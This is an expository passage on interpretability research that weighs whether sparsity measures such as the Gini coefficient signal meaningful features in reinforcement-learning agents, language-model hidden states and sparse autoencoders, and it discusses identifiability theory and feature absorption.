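A low temperature $\tau$ gives nearly all of a group's sum to its largest value. Obando-Ceron and colleagues, who compute a Gini coefficient from pooled activations, added this layer to reinforcement learning agents. They mostly used FastTD3, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates how good those actions are. On five simulated humanoid tasks, agents with the layer in the actor, or in both networks, learned faster and earned clearly more reward than standard agents. The gains were smaller with the layer in the critic alone. The most effective version had two groups of 64 units.

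The layer largely determines the Gini coefficient of its own output. The coefficient is 0 if every group is uniform, and $1-1/V$, or 0.984 for groups of 64, if one unit in each group has the whole sum. Between these extremes, it depends on $\tau$. The same input values (2, 1, 0, 0) give a coefficient of 0.431 at $\tau=1$ and 0.653 at $\tau=0.5$. A higher coefficient in these agents therefore mainly confirms that the layer works as designed. It can't establish that sparsity produced the extra reward, because the layer also keeps the activations within fixed bounds, which could itself make training more stable.

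A high Gini coefficient can be a sign of damage in an ordinary network. The same researchers trained an image classifier and shuffled its labels every 20 epochs to imitate the shifting targets of reinforcement learning. More of its neurons became dormant, a symptom of what they call representation collapse, and adding simplicial embeddings reduced the problem. Dormant neurons raise the Gini coefficient, as dead latents do in an SAE, but simplicial embeddings can also raise it.

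The paper's introduction lists interpretability among the benefits of sparse and discrete representations, a premise it takes from three earlier papers. To explain the gains, the paper measures prediction errors, disagreement between critics, the size of the activations and their effective rank, which reflects how many independent directions they use across inputs. An agent could improve on all of these measures without any of its units becoming easier to understand.

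### Harder tasks and sparser hidden states

In a paper accepted at NeurIPS 2026, Jin and colleagues reported a link between difficulty and sparsity in the last hidden state, the vector that a language model's final layer produces at the last token of the prompt. They tested models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families with 1 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They asked for direct answers because the pattern was less stable when the models reasoned step by step.

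The paper's appendix defines the Gini coefficient, but the reported results use top-k energy, the Hoyer measure, L1 and effective rank. Effective rank here is $e^H/d$, where $H$ is the entropy of the squared activations in a single vector of $d$ units, so a *lower* value means a sparser state. The reinforcement learning study defines effective rank differently. The results are evidence about concentration in general but do not show how the Gini coefficient would have behaved.

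The paper varied difficulty in four ways:

| Kind of difficulty | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning complexity | Five levels of maths problem in MATH-500 | In Qwen2.5-7B, top-10% energy, Hoyer and effective rank each had a correlation with difficulty of more than 0.89 in size |
| Answer choices | 10, 15 or 20 options per question, in 14 subjects | In Qwen2.5-3B, top-k energy and Hoyer rose and effective rank fell as options were added |
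| Knowledge conflict | A passage that agreed with or contradicted what the model had learned | In Qwen2.5-3B, conflict changed top-5% energy by +0.06, top-10% energy by +0.05, Hoyer by +0.04 and effective rank by −0.03 |
| Context length | 8,000 to 64,000 tokens of background text | The final layers became sparser with longer text, while the middle layers hardly changed |

The high correlations on MATH-500 appear to be based on averages for the five difficulty levels. With only five points, an absolute correlation must exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level, so values just above 0.89 only narrowly pass. Correlations across individual problems are much weaker. On a larger set of maths problems, DeepMath-103K, the correlation between difficulty and top-10% energy was 0.130 in Qwen2.5-3B and 0.271 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, so difficulty accounts for about 2% and 7% of the variation in top-10%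 energy between problems. The paper also reports p-values below $10^{-117}$ for Qwen2.5-7B, but with 10,000 problems, a correlation of about 0.23 is enough to produce them.

The correlation with top-10% energy also depends on the layer. At layer 8 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, it became negative (−0.089), so the paper limits its main claim to the last hidden state.

Prompt length could explain part of the pattern. Jin and colleagues describe adding answer choices as a way to isolate difficulty, since the question stays the same. But ten more options also make the prompt longer, and in their fourth experiment, longer prompts produced sparser states. A control that added the same number of tokens without adding difficulty would help separate the effects of length and difficulty.

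However, length cannot be the whole explanation. In another experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B was asked for the colour of the inside of a mango after a short context. Top-10% energy was 0.672 after a true sentence about bananas, 0.677 after a sentence about the capital of Canada and 0.694 after a false sentence about bananas. The shortest context, the single word "Promotion", produced by far the sparsest state, at 0.820. A stray word makes the prompt odd more than it makes the question harder, which fits the paper's own explanation.

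The paper's explanation is that training gives a model dense, widely distributed states for the kinds of input it has learned to handle well, while the states for unfamiliar inputs remain concentrated in fewer units. To test this, the researchers trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts. Each fact linked two entities by a relation, and some facts followed from others by logical rules. The models had to complete three sets of facts: facts from the training data, new facts that followed by longer rules, and new facts that followed by shorter rules. The last set was the hardest because shorter rules often allowed several valid answers.

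The largest of these models, with 1.34 billion parameters, showed the expected order. After 2,500 training steps, its accuracy on the three sets was 81%, 63% and 38%, and its top-10% energy was 45.67%, 45.86% and 46.22%. The energy values spanned only about half a percentage point, and the range was even narrower in the three smaller models. In the knowledge-conflict experiment, the difference was about five points.

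The change during training was larger. Top-5% energy rose from about 0.275 at the start to a peak of about 0.318 around step 1,300, then fell to about 0.278 by step 5,000. The researchers interpret the rise as the selection of useful features and the fall as the consolidation of those features into a broader representation.

If the units of a vector are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the largest 5% hold about 27.9% of the squared activation. The model's concentration was therefore close to that of random noise at both the start and the end of training. Its sparsity value was almost the same at both points, although its accuracy rose from near 10%, when it had learned nothing, to about 75%, when it had learned most of its task.

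The paper's mathematical account of this curve also has a gap. It attributes the early increase in sparsity to weight decay, but according to the appendix, the researchers trained these models without it. Something else must have caused the increase in this experiment. The account may still apply to models trained with weight decay, under the theorem's assumptions.

The paper also uses the finding to choose worked examples for a prompt that match the new problem in both sparsity and subject. With these examples, Qwen2.5-7B solved 76.6% of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 75.2% for the strongest baseline. The difference is seven problems out of 500, so it could easily be due to chance.

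None of these experiments tests interpretability. The paper describes a sparser state as one in which the model uses a more concentrated set of features, but it measured individual units of the hidden state, which need not correspond to features. The experiments also did not examine what the strongest units responded to. Sparser states went with worse answers. On MATH-500, the correlation between top-10% energy and accuracy was −0.915. Anyone who treats sparsity as a sign of clear concepts would have to explain this result.

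### A latent's effect on the vocabulary

In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) measured what a latent does to the language model's output, which a code's activations do not directly show. They used the weights of the SAE and the language model, without running any text. They took the latent's decoder direction, applied the model's final normalisation and multiplied the result by the unembedding matrix, which converts an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The tokens with the highest scores are those the latent makes more likely. For one latent in Gemma-2-9B, these included "freezer", "ice", "chilled" and "frozen".

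They considered 23 candidate metrics for picking out latents with a recognisable meaning of this kind. One was the Gini coefficient of the top token scores, which is high when a latent favours a few of its top tokens much more than the others. The coefficient depends only on the scores, so the freezer latent's would be the same if its scores belonged to ten unrelated words.

After comparing how the 23 metrics ranked the latents, Liu and Deng kept three that overlapped only moderately:

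- Levenshtein similarity, which measures how alike the top ten tokens are in spelling.
- Cosine similarity, which measures how alike the model's own embeddings of those ten tokens are.
- The entropy of the top 100 scores, which is low when a few tokens stand out.

Only entropy measures concentration, while the other two depend on which tokens are at the top. The selection was meant to avoid redundancy, so the omission of the Gini coefficient does not mean it performed badly.

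Entropy is not simply a substitute for the Gini coefficient, either. The paper passes the scores through a softmax before computing entropy, so the result depends on the differences between scores, whereas the Gini coefficient depends on their ratios. Adding 10 to each of the scores (1, 2, 3) leaves the entropy at 0.83 but lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.222 to 0.037. Multiplying the original scores by 10 leaves the Gini coefficient at 0.222 but lowers the entropy almost to zero.

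To check the three metrics, the researchers asked another language model, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, whether each latent's top five tokens expressed one coherent meaning. Agreement between its answers and the metrics' results averaged a Cohen's kappa of 0.83, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This figure describes the three metrics together, so it is not evidence for the Gini coefficient specifically. It probably also overstates how well the metrics handle borderline cases, because the sample contained only latents that passed all three tests or failed all three. The model was given no text in which the latents were active, so the result concerns only the meaning of the token lists, not whether each latent responds to the same concept in the input.

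Liu and Deng then tested whether these latents affect the model's output. They took a passage that strongly activated a latent, set that latent to zero and measured the change in the score of its top token. The median change was between 0.8 and 7.1 in the layers they tested, compared with at most 0.13 for a comparison group of latents that had failed all three tests. The effect on the model's predictions over the whole vocabulary was also much larger than for the comparison group.

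This is good evidence that the weights predict a latent's effect on the output, though part of the gap could come from differences in activation strength. The paired latents had decoder directions of similar length and were active on the same token, but the passage was chosen to activate the first latent as strongly as possible. The researchers did not match the strengths of the two latents' activations, and a stronger activation adds a longer vector.

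On average, 24% of latents per layer in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed all three tests. Looser cut-offs raise these shares to about 50%, and stricter ones lower them to about 10%. A latent can fail the tests and still be meaningful, because it can act on something other than the output vocabulary. In Llama-3.1-8B, many latents in the early layers matched particular *input* tokens and had no clear group of output tokens. Other latents influenced where the next layer directed its attention. In each layer tested, removing one of these latents changed the attention pattern by a median of at least 43 times as much as removing a comparison latent. Such a latent could have evenly spread token scores, and therefore a low Gini coefficient, while performing a specific function.

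### Effects of interventions and attributions to inputs

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) uses the Gini coefficient to test whether one kind of information is stored in one part of a model. Its method, neighbor distance minimization (NDM), rotates a model's activation space and divides it into subspaces, which are groups of perpendicular directions. It chooses the rotation so that, within each subspace, the activations for different inputs lie close to their nearest neighbours. If a subspace holds a single variable, such as the previous token, inputs that share a value should cluster together there, because the variable takes only one value at a time.

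They tested the result on GPT-2 Small, using circuits that earlier researchers had already worked out. A circuit is a set of components that together perform a known task, so the researchers knew what information should be present at each point. The test works as follows:

1. Run the model on two inputs that differ in one piece of information, for example the previous token.
2. Replace the contents of one subspace in the first run with the contents of the same subspace in the second, and measure the effect.
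3. Repeat this for every subspace.
4. Compute the Gini coefficient of the effects.

A value near the maximum means that replacing a single subspace accounts for nearly the whole effect. The table gives results for the first of five tests and the average over all five. The baselines use subspaces of the same sizes as NDM's but choose the directions differently.

| Method | Test 1, raw effects | Test 1, effects per dimension | Test 1, effects per unit of variance | Average, all tests and versions |
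|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original axes | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Random rotation | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Principal components (better of two orderings) | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| "Feature" baseline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| NDM | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The row for the original axes shows that effects can be unequal simply because larger subspaces contain more of the activation. Its coefficient is 0.33 for the raw effects but only 0.05 after dividing each effect by the number of dimensions in the subspace. NDM's coefficient in this test stays near 0.9 in all three versions, so subspace size does not explain it.

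NDM's advantage is less consistent in the other tests. For raw effects, the "Feature" baseline scored higher in the third test (0.73 against 0.63) and the fourth (0.74 against 0.50). Dividing the effects by dimension puts NDM ahead in both tests, but dividing by variance does so only in the fourth. The ranking therefore depends on which version of the effects the researcher chooses.

This use of the coefficient comes closer to measuring interpretability than the others because the experiment controls which information changes. A high value then means that a particular piece of information, such as the previous token, affects the model mainly through one subspace. But the coefficient does not show which subspace that is or what else it contains. If one of five subspaces held both the previous token and the subject of the sentence, a test for each could give the maximum value of 0.8, even though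 the method had failed to separate them. Huang and Hahn want different information to end up in different subspaces, and checking this requires comparing the lists of effects themselves. They assessed the meaning of the subspaces separately, by examining which inputs produce similar activations, and judged many of the subspaces interpretable.

The same caution applies to saliency maps, which score each input pixel or token by its influence on the model's output. The Gini coefficient of the scores' magnitudes is high when a few pixels or tokens receive most of the total. A concentrated map is shorter to describe and may be easier to read, but it may not be accurate. A method that assigned all the influence to one randomly chosen pixel would produce the highest possible coefficient. If a model's decision depends on many parts of an image, an accurate map should have a low coefficient. Testing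 accuracy requires changing the highlighted parts of the input and checking whether the output changes as expected from the map.

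## Arguments for and against reading sparsity as a sign of interpretability

Many of the arguments that sparse codes should have meaningful latents come from geometry and signal processing. The arguments against rely on small examples of codes that are sparse but meaningless, or dense but meaningful.

### Rotation and the choice of axes

One argument, set out in *From Approximation to Emergence*, is that the axes of a dense code are arbitrary. Rotating such a code leaves its reconstruction unchanged if the decoder's directions rotate with it. Let the columns of $D$ be the decoder directions and let $R$ be a rotation. Then

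$$Dz=(DR^{\top})(Rz)$$

so the new code $Rz$ and the new directions $DR^{\top}$ produce the same vector as before. If the old latents had clear meanings, the new ones would be mixtures of those meanings, yet the reconstruction error would be the same for both.

Sparsity can make one pair of axes stand out, as a plot of two latents shows. Each input is a dot whose coordinates are its activations on the two latents. If both latents vary freely, the dots might form a round cloud centred on the origin. Rotating the axes changes every dot's coordinates, but the cloud looks the same from any angle, so no pair of axes stands out. If only one latent is active at a time, the dots lie along the axes and form a plus sign. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees then puts every dot midway between two axes, so each input has two equally large activations instead of one.

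The table gives averages over all the dots. Dots in the plus sign are at distance 1 from the centre, and negative activations are counted by their magnitude.

| Turn of the axes | Plus sign, L1 | Plus sign, Gini | Round cloud, Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.221 |
| 10° | 1.16 | 0.350 | 0.221 |
| 22.5° | 1.31 | 0.207 | 0.221 |
| 45° | 1.41 | 0 | 0.221 |

For the plus sign, the Gini coefficient is highest when the axes line up with the arms, so a high value here is a sign of the right axes. Quarter turns and mirror images fit equally well, but they only swap the latents or reverse their signs, so they don't mix meanings. An SAE with a ReLU allows less freedom in the choice of axes, because it cannot produce the negative activations that most rotations require.

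The axes can also be fixed without sparsity. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, trace the rotation problem to a symmetry of the Gaussian distribution. They restate Pierre Comon's 1994 theorem that the symmetry disappears if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian. For example, if two independent latents vary evenly between −1 and 1, their plotted values fill a square. A tilt in the square is easy to see, even though both latents are active at nearly every point. Comon's theorem needs at least as many dimensions as sources, so it does not cover superposition, where features outnumber dimensions.

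An SAE can also produce a sparse code for data that has no arms. A TopK SAE with $k=1$ and many latents would give nearly every dot in the round cloud a single active latent, so the code for each of those dots would have the highest Gini coefficient possible for that number of latents.

### When a sparse code recovers the underlying features

The argument for sparsity is stronger if a network's activations are sums of a few underlying features, because a sparse code then has the same form as the data. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) support part of this premise in *From superposition to sparse codes*. They gave a vision network an image of an elephant, an image of a pink ball and an image of both. The sum of the network's vectors for the separate images resembled its vector for the combined image. Over ten such examples, the resemblance was well above a baseline taken from the single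 images ($p<10^{-5}$), whereas summing the raw pixels had no such effect ($p\approx0.88$). Ten examples are a small sample, and the test does not show that a typical sum contains only a few features.

If it does, compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, gives conditions for undoing the sum. Suppose $N$ features share $M$ dimensions, at most $K$ of them are active at once, and their directions are known and suitably spread out. Sparse coding then recovers their activations with high probability if

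$$M > C\,K\log\frac{N}{K}$$

for some constant $C$. With 4,096 features, 40 of them active, the right-hand side is about $185\,C$. A network with 768 dimensions therefore has enough room if $C$ is below about 4.

An SAE has a harder task because it must also learn the directions, a problem known as dictionary learning. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (2018) calls a solution essentially unique if every other solution differs from it only in the order and scale of the directions. Squires and Ravikumar prove a classic result of this kind, which requires that:

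- each activation vector is an exact weighted sum of at most $s$ feature directions;
- any $2s$ of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others;
- every combination of $s$ features can occur, in any mixture of strengths;
- the full distribution of activation vectors is known, as if from unlimited data.

Researchers usually state the condition on the directions in terms of the spark, the smallest number of directions that are linearly dependent. The spark must be greater than $2s$. If two different codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $s$ active latents, produced the same vector, then $D(z-z')$ would be $0$. Since $z-z'$ has at most $2s$ non-zero entries, some set of $2s$ or fewer directions would be linearly dependent, which the condition rules out.

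Three directions in a plane show what can go wrong outside this guarantee. They point right, up and diagonally between the two, each with length 1. Any two are linearly independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent. With two active latents, the vector (2, 1) has more than one code. It can be written as 2 steps right and 1 step up, [2, 1, 0], or as 1 step right and 1.41 steps along the diagonal, [1, 0, 1.41]. Both codes have an L0 of 2. The diagonal code has the lower L1 (2.41, compared with 3), but [2, 1, 0] has the higher Gini coefficient (0.444, compared with 0.391). L1 and the Gini coefficient therefore rank the codes differently, and neither ranking is evidence about which features were present.

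The spark condition is also hard to check. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) notes that computing the spark is NP-hard, so researchers use substitutes such as the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest overlap between any two directions of length 1. The spark is at least $1+1/\mu$, so codes are unique if $\mu(2s-1)<1$. For 40 active latents, this requires every overlap to be below 0.013. But with 4,096 directions in 768 dimensions, at least one pair must overlap by about 0.033 or more, a geometric limit called the Welch bound. The test therefore can't guarantee uniqueness for more than 15 active latents in a dictionary of this size, though codes with 40 might still be unique.

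Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, replace the strict requirements with four looser ones. Reconstruction error must be low, the data must sample the activation space densely, features that occur together must have distinct directions, and features must occur in varied combinations. They express the requirement for distinct directions as

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2$$

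for every code $z$ whose active latents all come from two observed inputs. If $\delta$ is small, the reconstructed vector has nearly the same length as the code, so the directions cannot largely duplicate or cancel each other. Two SAEs that meet the formal versions of these conditions must learn nearly the same directions and codes, apart from order and sign.

Standard SAEs fall short of this in practice. Nelson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and $k=40$ on the language model Pythia-160M, changing only the random seed. They matched the latents of each pair of SAEs and divided the number active in both codes by the number active in either. The average was 0.398, or about 23 of the 40 active latents in common. L0 was 40 in both SAEs, so it could not reveal the disagreement. If there is one correct set of features, the two runs cannot both have found it. Agreement would not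 have proved that the latents matched the network's features, since two runs can be wrong in the same way.

Part of the difficulty may lie in the encoder. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that a standard SAE encoder can't recover every sparse code when features outnumber dimensions and two or more can be active together, even where a unique sparse code exists. This is because the encoder matches each input against one pattern per latent. For one feature's activation to be right however strong another feature is, its pattern must be perpendicular to the other feature's direction. $N$ features would need $N$ dimensions to meet this condition for every pair.

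On artificial data, Nelson and colleagues raised the overlap between runs from 0.487 to 0.997 by using an encoder that refines its answer over five steps, which suggests that the simple encoder was the main obstacle there. Extreme sparsity is the favourable case for the simple encoder. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover the features fully as they become so rare that almost every input contains at most one, provided that the code is wide enough and no two feature directions have a positive overlap.

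These theorems assume that the underlying features are sparse, whereas the Gini coefficient measures the sparsity of the code. We would expect a high coefficient if the features are sparse and the SAE has found them, but a wide TopK SAE with a small $k$ will have a high coefficient regardless.

Recovering the features would also make a code interpretable only if people can understand the features themselves. Klindt and colleagues assume they can, reasoning that a neuron that responds only to elephants is easier to understand than one that responds to elephants and balls. The assumption is plausible for elephants, but a network may also represent properties that people have no concept for.

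### Explanations short enough to read

Sparsity makes explanations short enough to read, whether or not the latents recover the underlying concepts. An explanation of one output lists the active latents and their contributions, and a person can read a list of ten terms but not a list of a thousand. Zhang and Wang argue that even in an ideal SAE, where every latent matches exactly one concept, an explanation with thousands of active latents would be unusable, although each term would be clear.

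They therefore treat per-input sparsity as a separate requirement, alongside four others: each latent should respond to one concept, and the latents should not duplicate each other, should cover all the relevant concepts and should not be dead. They describe the five as necessary but not sufficient for causal use, because the rest of the network may not use a latent as its label suggests.

Under the readability argument, sparsity is part of interpretability, but it isn't evidence that the latents have meanings. A short list can still be hard to understand. Zhang and Wang give the example of an explanation that highlights only the word "Socrates" in a syllogism. The word could matter because it names a particular person, is the subject of a premise, acts as a logical variable or simply has a capital letter. An explanation with one polysemantic latent has the same problem.

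The argument also supports L0 more than it supports the Gini coefficient. A person could read a code with 10 equally active latents out of 100, but not one with 1,000 equally active latents out of 65,536, even though the first code has a Gini coefficient of 0.900 and the second has a higher one of 0.985.

### The same Gini values with and without meaning

The simplest objection is the shuffling argument: reordering the latents separately for each input makes their meanings arbitrary without changing any per-input Gini coefficient. Such a shuffle can change per-latent sparsity, so it might seem enough to report the coefficient in both directions. A small example shows that it isn't. Two codes, each with two latents, represent the inputs "cat", "dog", "car" and "bus":

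| Input | Sorted code, latent 1 | Sorted code, latent 2 | Mixed code, latent 1 | Mixed code, latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Dog | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Bus | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both codes, each input activates one of the two latents, so every per-input Gini coefficient is $1-\frac12=0.5$. Each latent is active on two of the four inputs, so every per-latent coefficient is also $1-\frac24=0.5$. But only the sorted code separates animals from vehicles. In the mixed code, one latent responds to cat and bus, and the other to dog and car.

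Swapping the rows for "dog" and "bus" turns one code into the other. No statistic that treats the inputs as interchangeable changes under this swap, but a latent's meaning does, because it depends on which inputs activate the latent. There are three ways to divide four inputs into two pairs, and all three give the same Gini values. There are about $5\times10^{28}$ ways to divide 100 inputs into two groups of 50, and very few match a concept that anyone would recognise.

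Even when people can see the inputs, whether a group is meaningful depends on the concepts they have in mind. Klindt and colleagues illustrate this with the words "apple", "orange" and "android". The odd one out is "android" if the subject is fruit, but "orange" if it is operating systems.

Defenders of sparsity can answer this example by pointing to reconstruction error. Suppose the network's vectors for "cat" and "dog" are both close to (1, 0), and those for "car" and "bus" are close to (0, 1). The sorted code can reconstruct all four with almost no error. In the mixed code, latent 1 has the same activation for "cat" and "bus", so both get the same reconstruction. The best single reconstruction is the midpoint (0.5, 0.5), with a squared error of about 0.5 for each. An SAE trained on these vectors would therefore learn the sorted code.

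If the network instead had similar vectors for "cat" and "bus", the same training would produce the mixed code. Reconstruction makes the latents reflect the network's own groupings, which may differ from those a person would choose.

### One latent for every input

A sparse code with low reconstruction error can still be uninterpretable if there is no limit on its width. The infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues describe, with one active latent per input, reconstructs perfectly only because its directions fill the whole space. For a finite set of inputs, an SAE with as many latents as inputs could, in principle, also reconstruct perfectly by storing each activation vector as a decoder direction. No latent would be dead, and both per-input and per-latent sparsity would be at their maximum. But the code would be useless as an explanation, because even related inputs, such as two sentences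 about elephants, would have no latent in common.

If activations could point in any direction, an SAE would need an impossible number of latents to handle new inputs in this way. To keep the squared error below 10% of a vector's squared length, some latent's direction must be within about 18 degrees of the vector. Covering all directions this closely in 768 dimensions would take more than $10^{380}$ latents. Real activations occupy a much smaller part of the space, but an SAE with a few million latents still cannot store a separate direction for everything it might encounter. It has to reuse latents, and defenders of sparsity hope that this forces the latents to represent general properties.

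The useless code results from combining unlimited width with extreme sparsity. Having only one active latent is not a fault in itself. K-means clustering also assigns each input to a single unit, but it has a limited number of units. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work on vision networks in which K-means scored better than SAEs on measures of interpretability.

### Clear meanings in dense codes

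An interpretable code also need not be sparse. A weather station that records temperature, air pressure, humidity and wind speed produces four non-zero numbers almost every day, and each has a clear meaning. A latent that is active on every noun would respond to a large share of words, but its meaning would also be clear. A per-latent measure of sparsity would still rank it below a latent that responds to ten unrelated rare words.

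SAE experiments offer only weak support for this point. Gao and colleagues report that the latents of an SAE with 2,048 latents and $k=512$ were easy to explain on average, because many of them were active on a very large share of tokens. But their test checked only whether a latent was active, not how strongly. If a latent is active on 95% of tokens, the explanation "every token" covers all of its activations and is right 95% of the time, without describing what the latent represents. They acknowledge this flaw and propose a test that also uses activation strength but takes more compute.

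The noun latent and the weather station show that sparsity is not necessary for interpretability, and the mixed code shows that it is not sufficient. Sparsity could still be a sign of interpretability if it is more common among interpretable codes than among others, but invented examples cannot show how often the two occur together in trained SAEs.

### Sparsity, reconstruction and limited width together

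Defenders of SAEs can accept all these counterexamples, because they claim that a code is likely to be interpretable if it is sparse, reconstructs the network's activations well *and* has a limited number of latents. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes the first two conditions as complementary, because the reconstruction term stops the encoder from producing sparse labels unrelated to the activations, and the sparsity penalty stops it from using many small activations on every input. Limiting the number of latents prevents the code from using a separate latent for every input. A Gini coefficient reported without the reconstruction error and the number of latents therefore leaves out most of the evidence the claim depends on.

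This combined claim is much more plausible but harder to apply, because nobody knows the right number of latents for a real language model. Zhang and Wang explain that an SAE with fewer latents than there are concepts must either leave some concepts out or combine several in one latent, while an SAE with too many will have dead or duplicate latents. Gao and colleagues also warn that comparing reconstruction errors between SAEs of different widths is unfair, because a wider code can achieve a low error more easily.

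Even at the same width and L0, an SAE with lower reconstruction error can learn a less repeatable code. On Pythia-160M, the five-step encoder that worked well on artificial data lowered the error from 0.179 to 0.148, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.526 to 0.375. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of training the encoder and not to a limit on what it can represent.

Some errors would remain even with perfect training. Suppose that two features, such as thunder and lightning, always occur together and in the same proportion in the training data. A single latent for both would reconstruct the activations as well as two would, and the code would be sparser, so a sparsity penalty favours merging them. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that reconstruction alone cannot reliably separate features that always occur together. The identifiability theorems exclude this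 case by requiring features to occur in varied combinations, a requirement that *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, also emphasises. It is unknown whether real text provides enough variety.

Much of the dispute therefore turns on whether sparse training finds the features that the network itself represents. High scores on tests of interpretability would not settle this, because a latent can respond to a clear concept without matching anything the network uses. Settling it requires data whose true features are known, or a comparison with SAEs that could not have learned them.

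## Whether sparse training recovers the underlying features

Sparse training can miss the features that a network represents, and the pressure towards sparsity is itself one of the causes.

### Feature absorption

Sometimes the sparsest code is not the correct one, even when it and the correct code both reconstruct the input perfectly. In feature absorption, a general latent stops firing on some inputs because a more specific latent also represents the general feature there. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) describes absorption as a way for SAEs to improve their sparsity by mixing hierarchical features. The standard example, from *A is for Absorption* (2024), concerns the first letters of words.

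Suppose a language model represents "starts with S" and "the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, $\mathbf f_S$ and $\mathbf f_{\text{short}}$. Its activation is $\mathbf f_S$ on "sun" and $\mathbf f_S+\mathbf f_{\text{short}}$ on "short", which also starts with S. An SAE with one latent for each feature needs two active latents on "short". It can save one of them as follows:

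1. The decoder direction of the "short" latent turns towards $\mathbf f_S$ until it is $(\mathbf f_S+\mathbf f_{\text{short}})/\sqrt2$. An activation of $\sqrt2$ on this latent now rebuilds the whole vector for "short".
2. The "starts with S" latent is no longer needed on "short". If it stayed active, the reconstruction would contain $\mathbf f_S$ twice.
3. The encoder pattern of the "starts with S" latent changes from $\mathbf f_S$ to $\mathbf f_S-\mathbf f_{\text{short}}$. Its match with "short" is then $1-1=0$, so it stays silent there, while its match with "sun" is still 1.

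| | Separate latents | After absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents on "sun" | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on "short" | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of activations on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents, added up over 10 uses of "short" and 90 other S-words | 110 | 100 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |

A penalty on either L0 or L1 therefore favours absorption. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but absorption frees one of its $k$ places for another feature, which lowers the reconstruction error. The Gini coefficient is also higher for the wrong code, rising on "short" from $1-2/N$ to $1-1/N$ with $N$ latents. The dominance of the "short" latent rises from 50% to 100%.

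The error is hard to notice because the "starts with S" latent still looks interpretable. When it fires, the word nearly always starts with S. But it no longer fires on every such word, so anyone who uses it as a detector will miss "short" and any other word whose own latent has absorbed the feature.

The uniqueness theorems do not cover absorption, just as they do not cover the merging of thunder and lightning, because the feature for "short" never occurs without the feature for its first letter. If the strengths of these two features vary separately on "short", absorption also adds some reconstruction error, and whether it occurs depends on how heavily the training procedure weights sparsity.

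### Setting L0 below or above the true number

Absorption requires one feature to imply another, but Chanin and Garriga-Alonso show that ordinary correlation is enough to corrupt the latents if L0 is too low. They built artificial activations from five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature was positively correlated with the other four. They mostly used BatchTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, so the average number per input doesn't have to be a whole number.

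With L0 set to 2, the SAE learned all five features perfectly. With L0 set to 1.8, the latents for the other four features each acquired a component of the first. This SAE had started from the correct solution, so training moved it away. With negative correlations, the four latents acquired a negative component of the first feature instead. The researchers consider this case especially troubling because most concepts in language rarely occur together. A latent for French poetry, for example, might contain a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

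A hypothetical example shows why mixing features lowers the error. Suppose A and B are rare, perpendicular features of strength 1, and an input that contains either of them is equally likely to contain A alone, B alone or both. The SAE has two latents but can activate only one at a time.

| Input | Squared error with pure latents | Squared error if A's latent leans 32° towards B |
|---|---|---|
| A alone | 0 | 0.28 |
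| B alone | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.11 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.13 |

The pure latents have to leave out one feature whenever both are present. The leaning latent represents A alone slightly less accurately but captures most of the combination, so training favors it.

The same thing happened in a larger test with 50 perpendicular features in 100 dimensions. The paper gives the true L0 as 11, although the firing probabilities it states add up to only about 9.9. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the features exactly. With an L0 of 5, every latent mixed features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

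Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also built an SAE by hand from the true features and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its mean squared error was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the trained SAE, whose latents mixed features. At an L0 of 1 or 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much of the variance as the correct one. Researchers often compare SAE designs by plotting reconstruction error against L0, and such a plot would lead them to reject the correct SAE.

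To find the right L0 without knowing the features, the paper proposes a score based on the decoder directions. Most features are absent from any given input. If each latent's direction contains only one feature, most directions should therefore have almost no overlap with the input's activation vector. Mixed directions overlap with many inputs that don't contain their main feature. For a batch of $b$ inputs, the researcher computes the overlap of every input with every decoder direction, sorts all the results from largest to smallest, and reads off the value at position $n\times b$:

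$$s_n=\mathbf z_{\downarrow}[\,n\cdot b\,]$$

Here $\mathbf z_{\downarrow}$ is the sorted list, and $n$ is a number well above any plausible L0, up to about half the number of latents. The researcher trains SAEs at many values of L0 and looks for the lowest $s_n$. In the test with 50 features, $s_n$ was lowest at an L0 of 11.

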